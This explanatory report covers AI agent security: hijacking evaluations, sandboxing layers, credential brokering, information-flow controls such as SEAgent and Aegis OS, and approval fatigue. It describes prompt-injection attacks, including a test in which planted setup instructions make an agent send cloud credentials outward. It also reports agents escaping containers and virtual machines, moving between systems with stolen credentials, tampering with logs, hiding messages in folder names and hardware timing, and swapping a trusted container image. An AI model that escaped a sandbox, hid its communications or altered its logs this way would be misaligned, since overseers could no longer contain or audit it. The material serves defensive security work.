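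In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI, a center at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested five planted tasks on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Average success rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 57% chance of success, the average would have come very close to 100%. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, partly because a rare theft of a large amount of data can matter more than a harmless email that is sent often.

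A test with no failures does not rule out risk. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate *p* consistent with no failures in *n* independent trials satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that is still possible |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten trials are too few to estimate an agent's risk precisely, as Goel's experiment shows. Without defenses, the agent overstepped in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario. Simple defenses reduced this to zero in three of the four scenarios, but with ten runs each, the true rate in any of them could still be as high as 26%. In the fourth, Goel reports that filtering planted instructions reduced unsafe runs from nine in ten to five in ten. If the filter did nothing, a difference that large would still arise by chance about one time in seven.

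Even a 1% failure rate may be too high. An agent that does 20 tasks a day would fail about once every five days.

These limits apply only to the situations in the sample. Running one task 300 times reveals almost nothing about other tasks, and an attacker will look for situations that the tester left out. The strongest existing attack on CAISI's agent succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists then designed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to design it. More trials with the old attack would have made the 11% estimate more precise, but would not have shown how vulnerable the agent was to new attacks.

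Few organizations can search for weaknesses as widely as attackers collectively do. In a public competition that CAISI helped to analyze, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models, and they succeeded at least once against every model.

### What official and industry guidance covers

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) argues that most current controls are designed for systems that run briefly, under supervision or for a narrow purpose. Several bodies have begun to address this gap.

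In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The document uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, because an executive order of September 29 told federal agencies to use the new term. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

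In May, six agencies from five countries had issued broader advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which recommends introducing agents gradually and limiting them to low-risk tasks.

Two industry references are catalogs rather than test procedures. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, publishes a top-ten list of risks for agentic applications. MITRE's ATLAS catalogs attacks on AI systems, using the same approach as MITRE's ATT&CK catalog.

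| Guidance | On privileges | On sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US key practices | Limit access to what the task needs, and network access to approved addresses where possible | Map the ways agents could persist or communicate, and attack the controls before relying on them |
| Six-agency advice | Privilege is one of five groups of risks | Test agents with adversarial methods in simulated environments |
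| OWASP's list | One entry covers abuse of identity and privilege | One entry covers failures that spread from one component to others |
| MITRE ATLAS | One category covers ways of gaining higher privileges | Case studies describe attacks step by step |

The six agencies wrote that agents "require more thorough evaluations than LLMs", according to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*. OWASP's list and ATLAS are most useful for checking an inventory for gaps, because neither shows which rights a particular agent holds.

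The guidance also differs on which causes of harm it covers. NIST, NSA and CISA count an action as a control incident only if neither the operator nor an attacker instructed it, which excludes incidents caused primarily by prompt injection. ATLAS covers attacks by adversaries, so it does not cover an agent that deletes a backup by mistake. An organization assessing a privileged agent needs to consider both attacks and actions that no one instructed.

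More detailed US standards are still being developed. In January, NIST (2026) asked for information on how organizations secure agents. According to the Technology Policy Institute (2026), the most common requests in the responses included limited credentials for each agent, standard evaluations, and a version of NIST's security controls adapted to agents. The planned documents listed in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* include adapted controls for single agents and for groups of agents. By October 20, NIST had released only an annotated outline for predictive AI. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) also left open how to identify an agent within an organization.

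### Why flaw counts can mislead

The number of published flaws is a poor basis for comparing agents, partly because it can vary several times over depending on the list used. According to Pirch and colleagues, OpenClaw received more than 100 CVEs (flaws with an official number) in its first six months, including five critical and 41 high-severity ones. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 advisories for the same product by mid-April.

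The number of published flaws also depends on how hard people search. If researchers find half of one product's 100 flaws and 5% of another's 200, the second product will have 10 published flaws and the first 50, even though the second is less secure. In May, OpenClaw had about 30 times as many GitHub stars as IronClaw, so it probably attracted far more scrutiny.

Running the same attacks on each product gives a fairer comparison. OpenClaw did worst in that test as well, so its long list of flaws is not only a result of its fame. For someone assessing one agent, the details of the advisories matter more than their number, because the details show whether the installed version has the fixes, how quickly the developers responded, and whether the same mistake keeps recurring.

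## How much does isolating the agent limit the damage?

Even an agent with few published flaws can do great harm if someone misleads it while it has all of its owner's access. Isolation limits that harm without relying on the model's decisions. It protects files and machines well as long as the barrier holds, but it protects accounts much less, because an agent that handles its owner's email needs access to the email account.

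### Four barriers, from weakest to strongest

The simplest barrier is a separate user account for the agent, because the kernel then stops it from opening the owner's private files. OpenAI saw a similar limit when it replayed some earlier internal runs with new safeguards. In one run, an agent noticed that a resource had disappeared and, for no good reason, started logging in to its owner's other containers. It also tried to log in to containers belonging to the owner's colleagues, but failed. The agent was using the owner's access rights, which covered the owner's containers but not the colleagues'.

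A separate account adds almost no overhead, though the owner has to share every folder the agent needs. It limits the damage only if private files have the right permissions, the agent's account cannot use sudo, and the agent cannot exploit the kernel. The last condition is doubtful with a skilled agent, since OpenAI's kernel study found hundreds of flaws that let an ordinary account gain root access. The agent can still contact other programs on the same computer, including any that trust local connections.

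A container hides more of the machine. Linux conceals other processes, files and networks from programs inside a container, limits their processor time and memory, and can block selected system calls, according to the technology news site The Stack. Containers start quickly, but their files disappear with them unless saved elsewhere. Containers also depend on the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let an agent escape. In July, OpenAI's agents left a container through a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026).

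An extra layer can make such an escape harder. Google's open-source tool gVisor intercepts many system calls before they reach the host's kernel, so an attacker may need one flaw in gVisor and another in the kernel. Anthropic runs code for its chat product, claude.ai, in gVisor containers on its servers. Each container lasts for one session and has no access to the user's computer, so a misled agent can do little damage there, but it also has no lasting workspace.

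A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel and few other parts. An agent that becomes root inside it controls that kernel but not the host's. To escape, the agent must exploit another flaw, either in the software that runs the virtual machine or in the host. The isolation also depends on the host sharing no more than the agent needs, and Claude Cowork's virtual machine did not meet that condition in July.

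Keeping the virtual machine small seems to help. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the Trail of Bits researcher whose virtual machine GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped three times. The researcher concluded that standard virtual machines expose too much code to attack, and that running one with a display adds to the problem. According to a result quoted in a reader's comment on the post, the model also attacked Firecracker, virtual machine software designed to be minimal. It froze the computer but did not escape, though it might have with more time. An agent that operates programs through a screen needs a display, which limits how small its virtual machine can be.

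Virtual machines can also fail to start. When all of Cowork ran inside one, a failed start left the user without a working agent. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside.

A separate computer shares neither a kernel nor virtual machine software with the owner's computer. An agent that takes it over completely finds only what someone has put there. But the owner has to buy or rent the machine, keep it updated and copy work back and forth. Copying is a risk because a program the agent wrote can do damage when the owner runs it on their own computer. The isolation also depends on the agent having no way to log in to other machines. OpenAI's agents often moved between systems with stolen credentials, which work just as well between separate computers.

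When people recommend giving an agent a separate computer, they don't always mean a physical machine. A 2025 talk on OpenAI's safeguards, summarized by AI Engineer, advises giving a code-running agent "its own computer", which for Codex in ChatGPT meant an isolated container.

### The same agent behind each barrier

Suppose an attacker has taken control of an agent by planting instructions in text it read. The agent can write to one project folder and holds a login token for one email account. The owner's computer also contains private documents and a key to the company's cloud storage. The agent's network connection is unrestricted.

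| Barrier | Files it can reach | Accounts it can use | Machines it can reach | If it can also exploit the kernel it runs on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | All the owner's files | Email, cloud storage and any other account with a stored login | The owner's computer and whatever that can contact | Other users' files too |
| Separate user account | The project folder and files open to all users | Email | The owner's computer, with ordinary rights, and whatever that can contact | Everything on the owner's computer, including the cloud key |
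| Container | The project folder | Email | The container and whatever it can contact | Probably everything on the owner's computer |
| MicroVM | The project folder | Email | The virtual machine and whatever it can contact | Everything in the virtual machine, but it needs another flaw to reach the rest |
| Separate computer | A copy of the project folder | Email | The separate computer and whatever that can contact | Everything on the separate computer |

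The first barrier greatly limits the damage to files and accounts. The stronger ones mainly matter if the agent can exploit a kernel vulnerability. None of them stops the agent from reading the owner's mailbox and writing to people in the owner's name. If the network connection is open, the agent can also send the contents of the project folder anywhere.

### Network, credentials, settings and logs

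In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step asked Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Defenses in the model are meant to catch actions that the user did not intend, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Blocking the outgoing connection would have stopped the transfer regardless of who wrote the prompt.

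The usual way to restrict an agent's network access is to block all connections except those on a list. After the upload flaw in Cowork, Anthropic came to treat each entry on such a list as granting access to every function available at that address. The restriction can also fail if it is set up incorrectly. In July, OpenAI learned that a test environment run by its partner Irregular had mistakenly given models access to the public internet, although the models' instructions said they had none. Operators should therefore test the restriction from inside the sandbox before relying on it.

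An intermediary outside the sandbox can hold a key and add it to the agent's requests before passing them on. Because the agent never sees the key, it cannot copy it, post it for other agents or use it after the task ends. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's own password store and gives its virtual machine a token with narrower rights that lasts for one session. Canceling that token does not affect the user's login.

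This prevents theft of the key but not misuse of the account. An intermediary that adds the key to any request it receives becomes a confused deputy, so it has to check what each request would do.

The agent must not be able to loosen its own limits, even as root. Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Anthropic enforces two of them from outside the machine's kernel, and those two would still work if the agent became root inside the machine. Claude Code has a different weakness, because a privileged process outside its sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's approval can therefore let a command run outside the sandbox.

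Logs should go to a system that the agent cannot change. OpenAI reported that some of its models tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs in the July tests. It also observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool calls, but none affected the logs that its graders and monitors use.

Isolation can also hide activity from defenders. A company's security software usually monitors programs on the host, but it cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterward, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

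### How one shared service joins separate sandboxes

Suppose a thousand sandboxes have no direct connections to one another, but all of them can write to and read from a single service. Agents in any of the 499,500 possible pairs of sandboxes can then exchange messages through that service, even if the barrier around each sandbox is intact.

Removing the shared credential from OpenAI's package service did not stop agents from leaving messages there, because the rebuilt service still let them create folders without logging in. They put their messages in the folder names.

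The service could also have delivered programs. In July, an agent replaced a trusted container image (the stored files from which a container starts) with its own version under the same name. Any environment that later started from that image would have run the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that any did, but a stronger sandbox would not have prevented it, because the sandbox would have fetched the image as part of its normal operation.

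A safer design gives each sandbox its own copy of the service, or a read-only set of packages that staff have approved. Staff then have to add every new package by hand, which slows research. Even without a shared service, agents may be able to communicate through shared hardware. In a later OpenAI test, agents on separate virtual machines signaled to each other through the timing of hardware the machines shared.

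Personal agents also share services such as email, Slack and documents. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that these could connect agents just as the package service connected OpenAI's sandboxes. A planted instruction could then spread from one agent to the next like a computer worm. Green knew of no such attack outside tests when he wrote this in September 2026.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

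On July 20, the day after the alert, OpenAI required all workloads in the affected research environment to run in microVMs. It denied all outgoing traffic at first, and blocked access to the package service before removing the service entirely. Over the following weeks, it began adding separate network controls at each sandbox and around the whole cluster. It also banned high-risk workloads from reaching the internet indirectly through another service, which is how the July agents got out.

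Despite these measures, an agent working on a search task on September 20 sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured DNS server, which translates web names into addresses. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a more complete separation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that models in training now search a stored copy of the web. Full isolation is not yet possible, because tests need some outside connections to run and to let staff watch them. Anthropic had cut live internet access from its internal evaluations two weeks earlier.

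OpenAI then had teams of its strongest models attack the new barriers. Some teams combined several flaws to escape from microVMs, and OpenAI sent fixes to the projects that maintain the software. The company reports that the models found no easy way out that its monitors would miss. This is useful evidence about current models, but OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about.

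OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes how the company combines three layers of isolation during research: a sandbox that limits the model's rights, a virtual machine, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

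Staff can also stop jobs through a central system. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system fails. The halt happens on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The delay comes from those servers briefly storing whether a job may continue.

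The improvement over September is smaller than it looks. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the agent that reached the chatbot, as Stan reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). Monitoring detected the agent within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, so most of the delay came after the check had begun. The 35 seconds are counted only from when someone decides to stop the job. The automatic stop removes the need for that decision in the clearest cases.

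Thirty-five seconds is also long enough to send out a stolen key, and halting the model does not cancel keys it has already copied. A fast halt is most useful against long campaigns like the one in July.

### Is an isolated agent still useful?

An agent with no access to files or networks can do little for its owner. Pirch and colleagues similarly say that the usefulness of the agents they tested depends closely on how many features the agents support. OpenAI's practice supports this point. Before a release, its staff use new models outside the research sandboxes, with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk and relies more on the model's training, filters and monitoring at that stage.

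Isolation also slows work. After the July incident, OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or use internet-connected tools, and a significant number were still paused in mid-August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company reported great cost and delays to its research.

For some work, though, isolation makes an agent more useful. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the requests piled up. Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets the agent write in the project folder but denies network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84% because the agent could do more without asking. A programmer whose project and software packages are already inside the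 sandbox may lose very little.

The objection is much stronger for a personal assistant. The assistant that looked up a receipt and texted the owner's brother needed access to the mailbox and the right to send messages, so blocking either would have made the task impossible. CoSAI, an AI security industry group, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. Its example is an agent whose permissions specified which part of a gym's booking system it could call, but not whose reservation it could change. A sandbox could not have fixed this, because the agent had to reach the booking system to do its job.

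### What an individual user can do

OpenAI's research measures protect its own systems and the outside world from models in development. They do not determine which folders and accounts a customer connects to a finished product. Those choices remain with the user, who can limit the damage in several ways:

- **Share less.** Run the agent in its own account or on a spare computer, and give it only the folders it needs. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, or allow changes but not deletion. The second setting would stop an agent from deleting a backup, but perhaps not from overwriting it.
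- **Keep a backup out of reach.** Neither the agent's account nor any service connected to it should be able to change the backup, as the loss at PocketOS showed.
- **Give the agent its own accounts.** An assistant with a separate mailbox can work on the messages that its owner forwards, without access to the rest. This is less convenient, since the owner has to choose what to forward.
- **Prepare to cancel access.** The user should know how to revoke the agent's tokens from another device, because switching off the computer does not disable a copied key.
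- **Be careful with other people's prompts.** Anthropic's test shows that running a prompt from an email can be as risky as running a program from one.

A backup helps recover lost data even if every barrier fails, but it cannot make a disclosed email private again. So an owner who worries mainly about privacy should start by disconnecting accounts that the agent rarely needs.

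## Can rules enforced outside the model stop a harmful sequence?

Isolation does little to protect the accounts an agent needs for its work, so an owner who leaves a mailbox connected needs a way to limit what the agent can do with it. Rules enforced by software outside the model can stop a harmful sequence if the software tracks where data came from and all outgoing data passes through it. Current designs only partly meet these conditions.

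### Reference monitors and mandatory rules

A reference monitor has to check every access and resist changes by the programs it checks. It should also be small enough for people to verify.

How well a monitor protects a system depends on how strict its rules are and who can change them. Under discretionary access control, a file's owner can decide who may use it, and so can any program running under the owner's account. A misled agent can therefore open the owner's files to others without breaking a rule. Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that bind every program, and neither the owner nor the owner's programs can relax them. SELinux adds such rules to Linux. For example, it can stop a web server from reading people's home folders even if the owners have made their files readable to everyone.

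Two classic models of mandatory access control restrict how information moves. Bell–LaPadula keeps secrets from reaching people without clearance, and Biba keeps untrustworthy information from influencing trusted parts of a system. An agent needs both protections because it can leak private records and obey planted instructions.

### How SEAgent follows information

In January 2026, Ji and colleagues presented SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework for agents. Nobody can list in advance the minimal set of actions a task needs, so SEAgent's rules are based on where information came from before a tool call.

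Someone first has to label the tools. Each tool's labels record what it acts on (the local machine, an outside service or a physical device), whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is personal, and whether anyone has vetted that output. Agents and databases get simpler labels. SEAgent then handles a request as follows:

1. It starts a graph with an arrow from the user to the agent.
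2. Each tool call adds the tool to the graph, with an arrow from the agent. When the tool returns a result, SEAgent adds an arrow back. Database lookups and messages between agents add arrows too.
3. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the paths in the graph with its rules, starting with the most specific. The first match determines whether it allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.
4. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead.

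The researchers tested four rules, all of which refuse the call.

| Where the information came from | What the agent may not do next |
| --- | --- |
| An outside service whose output nobody has vetted | Write or execute anything of moderate or high sensitivity |
| A tool that reads highly sensitive personal data | Send an email |
| An unvetted database | Use any tool above low sensitivity |
| An unvetted agent | Use any tool above low sensitivity |

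In one demonstration, a user installs a third-party web-search agent with hidden instructions to ask the home's smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent is allowed to unlock the door and would normally comply, which makes it a confused deputy. SEAgent finds the path from the unvetted search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool, and blocks the call.

Step 4 goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default, so a dangerous path that nobody thought of gets through. SEAgent is also less mandatory than its name suggests. When a rule requires the user's approval, the user can choose to always allow that pattern, which creates a permanent exception that overrides the original rule.

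### Attacks, ordinary tasks and running time

On the AgentDojo benchmark, planted instructions succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and 0.8% of the time against IsolateGPT, an earlier defense that keeps tools apart. None succeeded against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, success rates against the unprotected agent ranged from 7% to 80% depending on the type of attack, and SEAgent reduced them all to zero.

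These zeros depend on correct labels, which people had checked, and on rules that fit the attacks. The rule against data theft covers only the email tool, and InjecAgent's data-theft attacks all send the stolen data by email. An agent that can also upload files would need another rule.

Ji and colleagues used API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks, to measure how much SEAgent hinders ordinary work. They ran the tasks once rewritten as single requests and once as the original conversations. Only the conversations used SEAgent's memory component, in which another model selects the earlier messages and results the agent needs.

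| Type of task | Correct calls, unprotected | Correct calls, SEAgent | Time, unprotected | Time, SEAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single request, one tool | 70.3% | 74.7% | 10.8 s | 9.0 s |
| Single request, two tools | 79.3% | 71.3% | 10.4 s | 11.2 s |
| Single request, three or more tools | 63.4% | 67.9% | 15.5 s | 12.8 s |
| Conversation, one tool | 75.8% | 77.8% | 1.8 s | 5.8 s |
| Conversation, two tools | 74.4% | 50.0% | 1.8 s | 5.6 s |
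| Conversation, three or more tools | 66.7% | 77.8% | 2.0 s | 3.1 s |

The researchers describe the overall loss in conversations as modest, since average correctness fell only from 73.0% to 68.3%, but it fell by 24 points on two-tool tasks. In a separate test with several agents, checking the rules took less than 6 milliseconds on average. The delay in conversations comes mostly from the memory component.

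SEAgent raised only two false alarms in the single-request version, both on tasks with three or more tools. The researchers turned the rules off in the test with several agents because they lacked information about the tools, so that test doesn't add to this evidence.

### Following a label through the shared folder

Information-flow control labels data and tracks it from step to step, so it can catch the leak in the shared-folder example, where a summary of a customer's private record reaches an outside partner. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, traces the idea to Denning's 1976 work.

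Let *R*(*x*) be the set of people who may receive the data *x*. Text based on both *x* and *y* may go only to people in both sets, *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*). Suppose the company's support staff and project team may receive the customer's record, but the partner may not.

| Action | Who may receive the data | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the record | Support staff and project team | Allow |
| Write the summary to the folder | The same people, because the summary is based on the record | Allow, because only they can open the folder |
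| Sync the folder to the partner | The same people, so not the partner | Refuse for the summary, allow for files the partner may receive |

The agent can still read the record and brief the team, but the rule blocks the disclosure. Because the label stays with the file, the rule also works if the agent writes the summary one day and syncs the folder the next.

The label is hard to keep when the model rewrites the text. Ordinary tracking follows values as a program copies them, but a summary may not share any sentences with the record. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that models routinely paraphrase, summarize and translate, and that a text can influence a later action without appearing in it. If the label is lost at the second step, the summary looks like any other note, and the sync sends it to the partner. The study's tracker, NeuroTaint, examines records of a run after it ends,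 so it can help an investigator find a leak but can't prevent one.

To be safe, the system has to assume that everything the model writes carries the labels of everything it has read. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), this leads to "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label. After reading the customer's record, the agent could not send the partner even a meeting agenda written in the same session.

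Giving each task a fresh context or labeling smaller pieces of text separately would limit the problem. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps the cautious labels but adds a second check. When data is about to go to an unfamiliar recipient, a checker receives the outgoing text and all the private records that might have shaped it, which helps the checker recognize paraphrased private data. This allows more useful work, but the decision depends on the checker's judgment, which may be wrong.

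SEAgent avoids the rewriting problem within a single request because it labels tools instead of text. Any call the agent makes after reading a record counts as following from that record. But its four tested rules would allow the sync if the record came from a trusted internal database, because they cover only email. The company could add a rule for syncing, but it might not stop a sync requested the next day, because SEAgent clears its graph after each request. Its memory component restores earlier results with their origins only if they seem relevant to the new request, and an instruction to sync the folder might not bring back the customer's record.

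### Limits drawn from the task

AgenticOS, the June 2026 design that gives an agent only the functions its declared task calls for, would stop the disclosure. The declaration, called a manifest, also sets rules for moving data between inputs and outputs. A manifest for answering the complaint would include the customer's record and the team's folder but not the partner, so the agent would have no sync function.

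The agent also never receives general tools for opening files, starting programs or making network connections. A gateway outside its environment holds the passwords and carries out approved requests. The agent may write a new skill but can't use it until the skill has passed tests and reviewers have signed it.

Syncing the project's files later would legitimately require both the folder and the partner, so AgenticOS still needs labels. Zhao and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent fetches data, has a model summarize it, saves the summary and uploads it. Each call is legitimate, so they propose analyzing the whole path and requiring approval for risky paths. They do not explain how a label on the data would carry over to the summary. They also acknowledge that an agent could leak small amounts of information through the length or timing of permitted messages, and propose padding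 and fixed sending times to slow these leaks.

### Changes that the owner can undo

Aegis OS, from October 2026, lets a coding agent work freely on a copy of the project and protects the original. Hui Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, describes three stages:

1. The system makes a copy of the project, which takes a few thousandths of a second on a Mac because the copy shares unchanged data with the original.
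2. The agent edits files and runs programs in a sandbox without asking permission. It sees placeholders instead of real keys, and a network filter inserts the keys only into approved kinds of requests.
3. When the agent wants to change the original, the system checks for conflicts with other people's edits and asks the owner to approve.

If the agent deletes the only backup in the project folder, the deletion affects the copy, and the owner can reject it. But nobody can recall a sent message, and if the network filter lets the agent contact the partner, the agent can send the summary before the owner reviews anything. The filter looks for passwords and keys, not customer records, and Zhao acknowledges that an agent could leak private source code through a permitted destination. If the sync happens only after the files reach the original folder, the owner has a chance to notice the summary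 in the list of changes first.

| Design | What must be trusted | What has been tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEAgent | The labels, the rules, the tools' supplier and the software that records calls | Two attack benchmarks, one demonstration with several agents, and ordinary tasks |
| AgenticOS | Hardware isolation, a small kernel, the software that builds and checks each environment, the manifests and the approvals | Nothing, because no working system exists |
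| Aegis OS | The computer's kernel, the Aegis software, and a setup that sends the agent's file changes and commands through it | 80 attacks, 50 scripted tasks and logs of 52 real sessions |

None of the 80 attacks succeeded against Aegis OS on either macOS or Linux, while 68 succeeded against a typical coding-agent sandbox with network access. Twenty of those 68 involve conflicts between several people's edits, which such a sandbox doesn't try to manage. Zhao wrote the attacks to test particular parts of Aegis OS, and turning off a part let its matching attacks through. This shows that the parts work as designed, but not whether they would stop other kinds of attacks.

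Zhao also reports that, in an early version, some of the Linux attacks failed only because a configuration error had hidden the agent's workspace, so the protection appeared to work without being tested.

### Human approval as a last resort

When the rules don't determine whether to allow an action, the system can prompt a person to approve or reject it. If these prompts are frequent, people pay less attention to each one, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

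Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence of carelessness. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

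The testers weren't working on their own computers or projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also making the case for auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. That model blocked 89% of the same commands, much better than the testers, but would have allowed the other 116. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

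Many users stop reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review was a factor in 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80, and uninformative requests in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

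One remedy is to ask the user for approval less often. In the 52 real sessions that Zhao analyzed, a system that asked before every change would have interrupted the user about 288 times per session. Asking only when the agent wants to change the original project would reduce this to about 27, and letting one approval cover similar changes for a limited time would reduce it to about six. These figures are calculated from one organization's logs. Each remaining approval covers more changes, so the benefit depends on whether the user reads the requests.

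Another remedy is to ask people about something they can judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision on a whole plan instead of many separate decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. They probably rejected some plans for poor quality rather than safety, but the rejections suggest that people read plans.

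*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes linking a request to earlier actions and showing their combined consequences. In the shared-folder example, the user would learn very little from a request to "sync project files", but would learn what they need to know from a request to send the partner a summary of a customer's private record. The system can write the more specific request only if it has kept the label.

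### Who writes the rules, and what do they block?

Ordinary users are not good at writing policies in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote rules beforehand with people who approved actions one at a time. Among the first 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval, though with only 16 people writing rules, the true difference could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. Approving each action wasn't reliable either. Across the whole study, people who used that method allowed 40% of the overreaching actions they saw.

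Ji and colleagues reply that labels make the job manageable, because a few general rules can cover many tools. A language model can also propose the labels for people to correct. On 80 tools, the model's labels agreed with people's at 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but agreement on sensitivity was only 0.77. The model rated a tool for opening web pages as low risk, while people rated it moderate because it could lead to phishing sites. With the model's label, SEAgent's rules would not restrict that tool.

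Rules can also block work the owner wants done. SEAgent's labeling guide rates sending email as moderately sensitive. If the mailbox counts as an unvetted outside service, the first of the four rules in the table prevents the agent from reading an email and answering it. The same rule would also stop the assistant that looked up a receipt for the owner's brother. The researchers suggest refinements such as allowing email to trusted addresses, which would let the assistant write to the brother but not to a new customer.

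Both of SEAgent's false alarms came from tasks where the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say labeling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent these false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that label would also let a planted instruction through. Aegis OS avoids much of this conflict by allowing almost anything inside the copy, but this leaves more for the owner to review at the end.

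### Can a tool go around the monitor?

A monitor that checks tool calls works only if every action goes through it. Pirch and colleagues note that earlier research assumed agents would reach almost all tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The protocol would have been a natural place to enforce rules, but many agents now connect to tools directly, so a monitor there misses some of their actions. SEAgent has a similar problem with shell commands, because a single command can read a private file and send it away, while SEAgent's graph shows only one tool call.

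Aegis OS faces the same objection, since coding agents come with their own tools for editing files and running commands. Zhao's answer is to turn off or intercept those tools and direct the agent to the monitored versions. The kernel then restricts any program the agent starts through them. The protection fails if the user sets this up incorrectly, or if an update adds a tool that the setup doesn't cover.

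AgenticOS is the most thorough answer in theory, because its agents would have no general commands they could use to bypass the rules. But existing software could not run on it without changes, and Zhao and colleagues expect to move functions over gradually.

A folder that syncs automatically is harder for all three designs to handle because the agent never requests to send anything. Either the sync program has to check the label, or the monitor has to treat writing to the folder as sending the file to the partner.
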